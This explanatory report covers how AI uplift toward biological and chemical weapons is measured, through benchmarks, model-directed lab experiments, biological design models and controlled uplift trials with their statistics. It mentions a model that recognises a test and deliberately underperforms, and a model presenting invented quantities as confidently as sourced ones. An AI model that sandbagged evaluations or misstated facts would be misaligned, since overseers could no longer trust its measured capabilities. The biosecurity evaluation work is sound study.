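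The low scores offer only limited reassurance. Gamow Labs offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers, so it benefits if current models do badly. Another competent laboratory might also have made a different decision from the one in the answer key. More importantly, someone recreating a known biological agent would have published work to follow and fewer open-ended choices to make than a drug-discovery team. Poor performance on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability to recreate known threats than about its ability to invent new ones.

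Most other tests give agents tidier evidence than a working laboratory produces. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The tasks use raw data because the images and charts in scientific papers are selected for publication and may hide the ambiguity researchers deal with every day.

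### Exploratory tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities has two levels in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) associates High with a novice pursuing a known pathogen and Critical with an expert pursuing a novel one. To prepare for the Critical level, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, from which it identified five bottlenecks for future tests to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation.

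OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate groups of tests for the two levels and another group that is only informational. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picked out three exploratory tests that go beyond the usual exams.

**Bio-Probe** tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training, which is an advantage over public exams. But with so few results, only a very high score would be convincing. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 13 or more right about one time in five.

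Good predictions could spare both malicious groups and legitimate laboratories some failed experiments. Whether the skill carries over depends partly on the subject, because a model that predicts well in a field with thousands of published experiments may predict badly in one with little public data.

**EUREKA-Bench** tests whether a model can invent new computational methods for biology, for example to predict how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. Graders score accuracy and novelty separately, which makes sense because a method can have one without the other. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it runs the test because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The test is a rather indirect measure of that risk, though, because a model can immediately test its ideas for software but gets no such feedback on ideas for new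 biological threats. GPT-6.2 Astra also did poorly when two pandemic specialists tried to elicit such ideas from it.

In **simulated laboratory automation**, a task from Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulation and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, all without human guidance once a run had started.

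Simulations are safer and faster than laboratory experiments. A model that could not complete the work in simulation would be unlikely to manage it in reality. Success would be harder to interpret, because a simulated experiment can only go wrong in ways that its designers anticipated, while real cells and equipment fail in many others. Sequitur also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which a novice would not have. OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on this test, so even a high score would not trigger any particular decision.

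*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

### Laboratory experiments directed by general models

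Language models have also directed experiments with real biological material. In a study published in December 2025, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard procedure for cloning, which here means putting a piece of DNA into bacteria so that they copy it. The team used harmless material.

GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the main reaction in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out by hand, measured the results and uploaded the data, and GPT-5 used the best results to plan the next round. People answered its clarifying questions but gave it no other guidance during the search. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

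Most of the gain came from the simpler of two improvements. GPT-5 added two proteins to the reaction, which gave a 2.6-fold gain. As far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used them together in a practical method before. A simple change to the handling of the bacterial cells gave a 36-fold gain, but other researchers had already reported a similar idea. OpenAI does not expect the new reaction to compete with the standard one for most purposes.

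The scientists also retested the top eight reactions, and many had smaller effects than before, although the strongest candidate held up. During the search, they had measured each variation only once, and choosing the best of many single measurements tends to select results inflated by chance. The final figures come from three repeat experiments.

Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, had been unsure whether GPT-5 would do more than draw on published research. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), he said that it had gone "meaningfully beyond that" and shown "some glimpses of creativity". His view is informed, but it comes from one of the project's partners.

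The team also had a robot carry out one of GPT-5's improved procedures. The new procedure was 2.13 times as efficient as the standard one when the robot did the work, compared with 2.39 times when people did. The robot's results were good enough to show which procedure was better, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

OpenAI says the findings may have implications for biosecurity, and there are reasonable grounds to agree. Genetic engineers use cloning for many purposes, and GPT-5 improved it by learning from experimental results instead of repeating textbook methods. But the task suited an AI system unusually well. Each round took only a day or two, success was easy to count, and little was lost when an attempt failed. Trained scientists also did the physical work. A novice with poor technique might have given GPT-5 misleading data, and the model could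 then have spent the next round trying to fix a nonexistent problem.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a larger project, in which they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported that the system tested more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures over six months and produced about 150,000 data points. The aim was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply, using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. The cost fell about 40%, from a previous benchmark of $698 per gram to $422.

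This is stronger evidence than the cloning study in both scale and automation. GPT-5 designed the experiments and learned from the results, while robots did the work that Red Queen Bio's scientists had done by hand. People still had to build and equip the laboratory. If such laboratories become common, poor manual skill could become less of an obstacle for all users, including malicious ones.

However, this task is a poor proxy for making a weapon. Robots are well suited to running thousands of small cell-free reactions, but work with a dangerous organism would be very different. A malicious customer would also have to get the work past the company running the laboratory, which can check what its customers are making.

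Successes like these are still few. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Each test in biology is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question, whereas in mathematics an AI system can generate and check many possible solutions at almost no cost. Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures were possible because each was small and a robot could make it.

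### Biological design models

Some biological design models generate proteins that bind to a chosen target. Others generate small molecules, modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells, or entire genomes. Related models predict properties, such as how a protein will fold or what effect a mutation will have.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, in nine categories that include protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. Developers adapted about one in five of them (253) from existing models, most often from ESM-2, a family of protein models. Decisions about the data and safeguards of a popular base model can therefore affect many later tools. Epoch AI removes information about safeguards from the public version of the database and offers that information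 to people with a legitimate interest.

Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from six universities warned in 2026 about AI models that can design viral shells and genomes or forecast how pathogens evolve. The researchers also said that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Such warnings help evaluators decide which tools to test, but only laboratory experiments can show whether a tool's designs work.

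The best public evidence that AI can design working whole genomes comes from a Stanford-led project that designed viruses able to infect only bacteria. About 5% of the designs worked. Bettelheim and Owens describe the project as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. Before this result, it was reasonable to doubt that AI-generated genomes would function, even if they looked convincing.

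Whether the success would extend to viruses that infect people is much less clear. A model that learns the patterns in one group of genomes could in principle learn those in another. But a virus that infects bacteria can be harmless and easy to test in large numbers, so skilled researchers could discard the 95% of designs that failed. A virus that infects people has to work in human cells and survive the immune system, and researchers cannot responsibly test whether a model's designs would do so.

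### General models with specialist skills

Developers can combine the two kinds of model by training a general model on more biological data or by letting it operate specialist tools. OpenAI does both with GPT-Rosalind, its series of models for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, the first version outperformed GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, with the most notable gain in planning DNA cloning.

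OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June 2026 version of GPT-Rosalind, which is GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse clearly malicious ones, and gave access only to approved organisations. On a private test about how changes to a real laboratory procedure affect the outcome, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

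Two of the tests in the system card measure whether a general model adds anything to what specialist software can do. In the first, the model receives five similar proteins that a leading structure-prediction program rates as likely to bind to a target, and it must identify the only one that does. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI set its threshold of concern at 50%.

OpenAI reasons that errors build up over a long project, so a step with a low success rate can hold back the whole project. If a project had four such steps, a team that succeeded at each one 20% of the time would complete all four in about one attempt in 600. If the team succeeded at each step 50% of the time, it would complete all four in about one attempt in 16.

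In the second test, the model competes against a free program at designing DNA sequences. The threshold of concern is an 80% win rate, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell significantly below it. Someone who needed only this kind of design would have done better with the free program.

Neither task is dangerous in itself. OpenAI argues that offensive work would probably require an expert understanding of how a molecule's sequence determines its function. Drug designers need this understanding too. The protein test measures it fairly directly, but a pathogen's harmfulness depends on many molecules working together inside a host, and a model could judge one interaction well but still predict the behaviour of a whole organism poorly.

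The tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 use closer stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) includes tests of predictions about a viral shell used in gene therapy, the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, and the entry of coronaviruses into cells. Such tests should give better evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they require more care because the data and methods behind a very realistic test could themselves be sensitive.

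The series can also operate other software. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from October 2026, describes a workbench that lets the model coordinate specialised scientific tools. OpenAI offers sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories. A biologist who could not previously run several design programs may now be able to ask for the result in plain English. Some experts whom Bettelheim and Owens cite would prefer single-purpose tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, because a system that acts independently is harder to predict.

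These tests cover chemistry much less than biology. The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has a risk category called "Biological and Chemical", but all six tests in it concern biology. Medicinal chemistry appears in the section on beneficial capabilities, where the tasks include predicting whether a molecule is toxic and working out how to make it. Drug designers need both skills, and the 2022 experiment with drug-discovery software showed that toxicity predictions can also be used to design toxic molecules. Good scores on those tasks would be relevant to chemical weapons too, but OpenAI did not set a threshold of concern for them.

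## Desk trials of people working with AI

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model. The results can differ from tests of the model alone, because a novice may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer, and an expert may get more out of the model than it could produce on its own. In a desk trial, participants answer questions, write code or draft plans without handling laboratory material.

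### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose whose ability to measure. Some recruit people with no scientific training, and others recruit biologists with doctorates who have never worked on weapons. They then split participants into at least two groups. The treatment group can use AI, while the control group has only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the most capable people all end up in one group. Alternatively, each person can do some tasks with AI and others without it. This cancels out differences between people, but what they learn on one task may help them on the next.

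A control group with no resources would make almost any chatbot look useful. The group needs a search engine, because someone planning an attack would have one, and much of the biology in chatbots' answers comes from papers, textbooks and forums that anyone can find by searching. Limiting people to ordinary searching has become harder, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers have to keep the control group from using these summaries or opening a chatbot in another window.

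Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task without a person. If the model does as well alone as people do with it, they may only be passing on its answers. They measure uplift as a ratio:

*U* = average score with AI / average score without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means AI doubled the score. If people with AI score above zero and the control group scores zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model may have enabled people to do something they couldn't do before.

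Questions with an answer key are easy to mark, but written plans need expert graders, who should not know which group wrote each plan. The graders usually follow a rubric, a list of things that a good plan must contain. Some rubrics also list *critical failures*, mistakes that would each ruin the plan. Nobody carries out the plans, so the graders can only estimate whether they would work.

### Early trials, 2023–2025

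In 2024, RAND published one of the first controlled trials. It had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use only the internet and others to use a language model from the summer of 2023 as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift ratio as 0.94, meaning the teams with a model did slightly worse.

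The trial could easily have missed a large effect because it had only four to six teams in each condition. For a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of five teams, the difference must be about twice the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between teams).

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, each group split into two conditions of 25. Graders scored their research on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The uplift ratio was 1.15, a small gain that was not statistically significant. Comparing two groups of 25 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so this was better evidence against a large effect than RAND's result. Both trials were fairly reassuring, but their results apply only to the models of 2023.

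Anthropic's trials in 2025 found larger effects. Vaccaro and colleagues list these ratios for two kinds of task:

| Model | Drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon | Planning how to reconstruct a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 in one trial, 1.5 in a later one | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not listed | 1.97 |

Newer models mostly gave more help, but such trials can be noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was statistically significant in the first trial but not in the second, which used the same kind of task. A gap of half a point between two models could easily be chance.

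### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed public trial of novices on written and computer ("in silico") tasks. The trial gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, including SecureBio's virology, molecular biology and pathogen exams.

Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects outside science and engineering, such as English, film and psychology. They worked on the written exams over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, but had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. They did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, in either the AI group or the control group.

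People had far more time than in most earlier trials, from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for the longest task. They could also consult several models and compare the answers, as a real user might. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
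| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, planning how to order DNA in pieces | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

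The exception was the long virology task, where AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If they are right, part of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source. But the task's instructions also accidentally left out a section, which makes this result the least reliable. Another ABC-Bench task, about DNA companies' checks on orders, was so hard that nobody in either group scored any points.

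#### Novices against experts

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including VCT (27.7% to 22.2%) and HPCT (41.3% to 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology exam, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Some experts might have done better with more time. But the novices without AI had the same limit as those with it and scored only 5.1% on VCT, so time alone does not explain why the AI group did so well.

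#### Models against people with models

On most tests, the best model working alone outscored the people using models. The scores were 49.2% versus 25.3% on the molecular biology exam and 60.5% versus 42.2% on LAB-Bench. On VCT, o3 had scored 43.8% when SecureBio tested it on the full exam, so someone who pasted each question into o3 and copied the answer would probably have beaten the participants' average of 27.7%.

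Participants seem to have trusted the models too little for this kind of test. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Deferring is a good strategy in an exam where the model is more accurate than the user, but in a long project it would also carry the model's mistakes into later steps.

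People with AI clearly beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, while the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. A simpler explanation is possible, because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that exam early.

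#### Weaknesses of the trial

The trial was smaller than its number of answers suggests, because all the written exams relied on the same ten people, typically two per question. Some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. A different ten people might have got noticeably more or less help from the models.

Participants also knew whether they had AI, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and this may have affected how hard they tried. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some people in the control group secretly used AI. Most people taking the written exams worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for high scores, so they had little reason to cheat. If some in the control group did, the true uplift would be larger than the measured uplift.

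The trial's best-known finding about safeguards is based on written comments, in which 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. The paper's summary states that these participants reported little difficulty, but some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. An AI system coded the comments, and it also flagged refusals by a model for 22% of the control group, who had no model to use. The participants clearly got a lot of help, but 89.6% is a poor estimate of how often safeguards fail.

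Even with AI, people were badly overconfident. When participants in the AI group said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control group. A confident mistake that loses a mark in an exam could waste months in a laboratory.

### Relative and absolute gains

The same result can look alarming or reassuring depending on how someone reports it. Suppose 5 of 100 novices answer a hard question correctly with the internet, and 20 of 100 do with AI. AI has made them four times as likely to succeed, yet four out of five still get the wrong answer. The absolute gain is 15 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 65% would also be a 15-point gain, but it would make novices only 1.3 times as likely to succeed.

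The odds ratio adds to the confusion. In the first case, success becomes four times as likely, but the odds go from 5:95 to 20:80, an odds ratio of 4.75.

The distinction matters even more in a long project, where errors build up. If a novice needed five right answers in a row, the same rise from 5% to 20% would make success about a thousand times as likely, but the chance would still be only about one in 3,000. People can retry and learn from mistakes, so these odds understate the chance of success.

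Absolute success is usually a better guide to present danger than relative gains, which are useful for comparing models and noticing a trend early, while most people are still failing. Ratios are less meaningful for ratings than for counts of right answers, because a ratio of ratings depends on where the scale starts. If a plan's rating rises from 4 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is 1.25. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same plan would go from 3 to 4, and the ratio would be 1.33.

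### Anthropic's trials with trained scientists

Trained scientists have less to gain from a model than novices, but they start closer to success. In 2026, Anthropic described two trials with PhD-level biologists in the system card, or safety report, that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview. None of the participants had expertise in bioweapons or biodefence.

In the first trial, participants had 16 hours, spread over up to three days, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The method was difficult but already published. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

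| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without biologists | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, much as in Zhang and colleagues' trial. How the two older models ranked is less informative, partly because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day.

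An average of 4.3 critical failures implies a much lower chance of success than the 1.8 that Anthropic would have found notable. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, about one protocol in 3,700 would have no critical failure at an average of 6.6, about one in 140 at 4.3, and about one in seven at 1.8. Real failures are not independent, so the exact figures are only illustrative. Still, models could improve for some time before anyone produced a working protocol, and then success could become common quite quickly. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out in a laboratory.

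In the second trial, which had no internet-only group, ten biologists used the model to write detailed plans involving a catastrophic biological agent. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This is a serious weakness for users who cannot recognise a bad idea themselves.

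#### Chemists and generalists

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports one of the few public uplift trials in chemistry. Anthropic asked ten PhD chemists to work on a plan for a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Uplift was mostly moderate, and participants felt the model had made up for expertise they lacked. The plans were plausible on paper, but they relied on untested physics and had scale-up problems the model could not solve. The model also made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

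Anthropic describes the uplift over the internet-only group as significant, but that group had only three people, so one unusually strong or weak chemist could shift its average a long way. The trial is reasonable evidence that the model helped these chemists, but it cannot show how much the model would help others.

In a separate biology trial, five teams planned a catastrophic scenario with Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The trial had no control group.

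Anthropic also used a beneficial task to test whether the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Each of six biologists worked with an expert in language models to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

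If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result therefore gives no reason to think the generalists were better, but it fits Anthropic's view that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. In a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The specialists were better at spotting small technical problems, including one the model had missed.

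Every team in both exercises had the model, so neither exercise measured how much more the model helps than the internet does by itself. The exercises are more relevant to a trained group that lacks one specialist than to a novice working alone.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

If researchers decide what counts as dangerous only after seeing the results, they can explain away almost any score. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a framework that sets the criteria beforehand. They define who counts as a non-expert, what kinds of attack the trial covers and how large an improvement must be to count as *material uplift*.

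The trial tested a pre-release model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For biology, participants needed at least one university-level course in a relevant life science but could not hold a degree in the field. They were therefore better prepared than the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' trial, though both studies tested "novices".

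One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised existing ones.

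Only radiological planning met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. In chemistry, the model helped people with the operational side of existing plans but did not improve the science. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the team retested it.

The chemistry result shows why control groups matter. The people with the model did not write scientifically better plans than the people with the internet, even though experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical plans. Without the comparison, that rating would sound alarming. The people with the model may have been unable to use its explanations, or the internet's explanations may have been good enough.

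The null result in biology deserves more weight than RAND's because the groups were much larger. For new plans, the team compared 49 people who had the model with 90 who did not. However, Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which makes uplift hard to establish because it requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05. This protects against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that strict corrections can hide a real danger, and that safety researchers should worry more about missing one.

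Requiring improvement on both new and revised plans is also questionable. In at least one field, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on the two tasks. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but made existing ones worse would not meet Amazon's definition. Yet a malicious novice would probably start from nothing. A better rule would treat material uplift on either task as a warning. Setting the rule in advance is still valuable because outsiders can see exactly what they disagree with.

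### Whether a very small trial can rule out uplift

In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published a much smaller trial to support the release of Beam, its first open-weight model. In the trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without a scientific background had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Scientists had already reconstructed that virus and published the work. Ten people used Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model.

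Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nearly all of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56. Without that person, that group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, and it treats the trial as only one part of its assessment. It still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group. Without one, there is no way to tell whether the person who scored 56 would have scored as high with only a search engine.

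Ten people are also too few to rule out success by a substantial minority. If a quarter of novices could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would still contain none of them about one time in 18. Both groups had a median score of zero, but an attack could come from an unusual person, so the outlier's score may be the most important result in the trial. It would be worth finding out what the outlier did differently and whether they could do it again on another task.

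Beam's low scores may partly reflect refusals. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam behaved as it should 65% of the time, while Kimi K3 did so at most 36% of the time. Reflection's report does not separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. This distinction is particularly important for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals. Beam doesn't seem to lack knowledge, since it had the highest HPCT score of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection tested.

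Reflection chose Kimi K3 for comparison to learn whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. That is sensible for a release decision, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps overall. If five successive models each improved novices' scores by 20% over the one before, each release would look like a small step, but together they would raise scores to about two and a half times the original level. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

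A result that is not statistically significant is not enough to show that a model gives no material uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers state in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them and then check whether the data rule it out. This requires many participants. In the invented example above, where success rises from 5% to 20%, a trial would need about 75 people in each group just to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

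## Laboratory trials with novices

A novice with a correct plan can still ruin an experiment, so laboratory trials have novices work with real but harmless biological material. The two trials with detailed public results had 153 and 10 participants.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site, formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some of the science.

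The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later admitted to occasional use of AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

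The trial had five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested accurate pipetting, and in the last task, participants measured an amount of RNA. For safety, the team chose unrelated materials for the different tasks.

Staff taught participants safety but nothing else. They gave them a goal for each task but no protocol, and left them to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

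Before the trial began, the team had registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
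| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That result needs some caution because the team tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

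The results surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the completion rates before they knew the results. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, though their ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

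### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the luck of one or two participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

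"No significant difference" does not mean that AI had no effect, because a trial this small can easily miss a real one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its *statistical power*). Suppose AI doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%. Then *n* = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. With the 76 or so that Active Site had, such a trial would detect the doubling only about one time in five.

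Active Site tested only for improvement (a one-sided test), which requires fewer people, but it would still have needed about 340 per group.

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected. The team had assumed, for example, that 59% of the control group would succeed at cloning, and only 18% did. Given the control group's actual completion rate, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

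The trial is more informative about absolute gains than relative ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The median forecast was 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. The trial excludes that 15-point gain, but it does not exclude the corresponding ratio of 2.25. The results suggest that models from mid-2025 did not make success common among these novices, though the models may still have doubled a small chance of success.

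### Progress short of completion

Many participants got part of the way through a task, and a simple count of successes ignores that progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary says 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

AI probably did help, but the evidence is weaker than 21 out of 22 suggests, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model of how far each person got. They estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

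The researchers also pooled the data from all five tasks, using a model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

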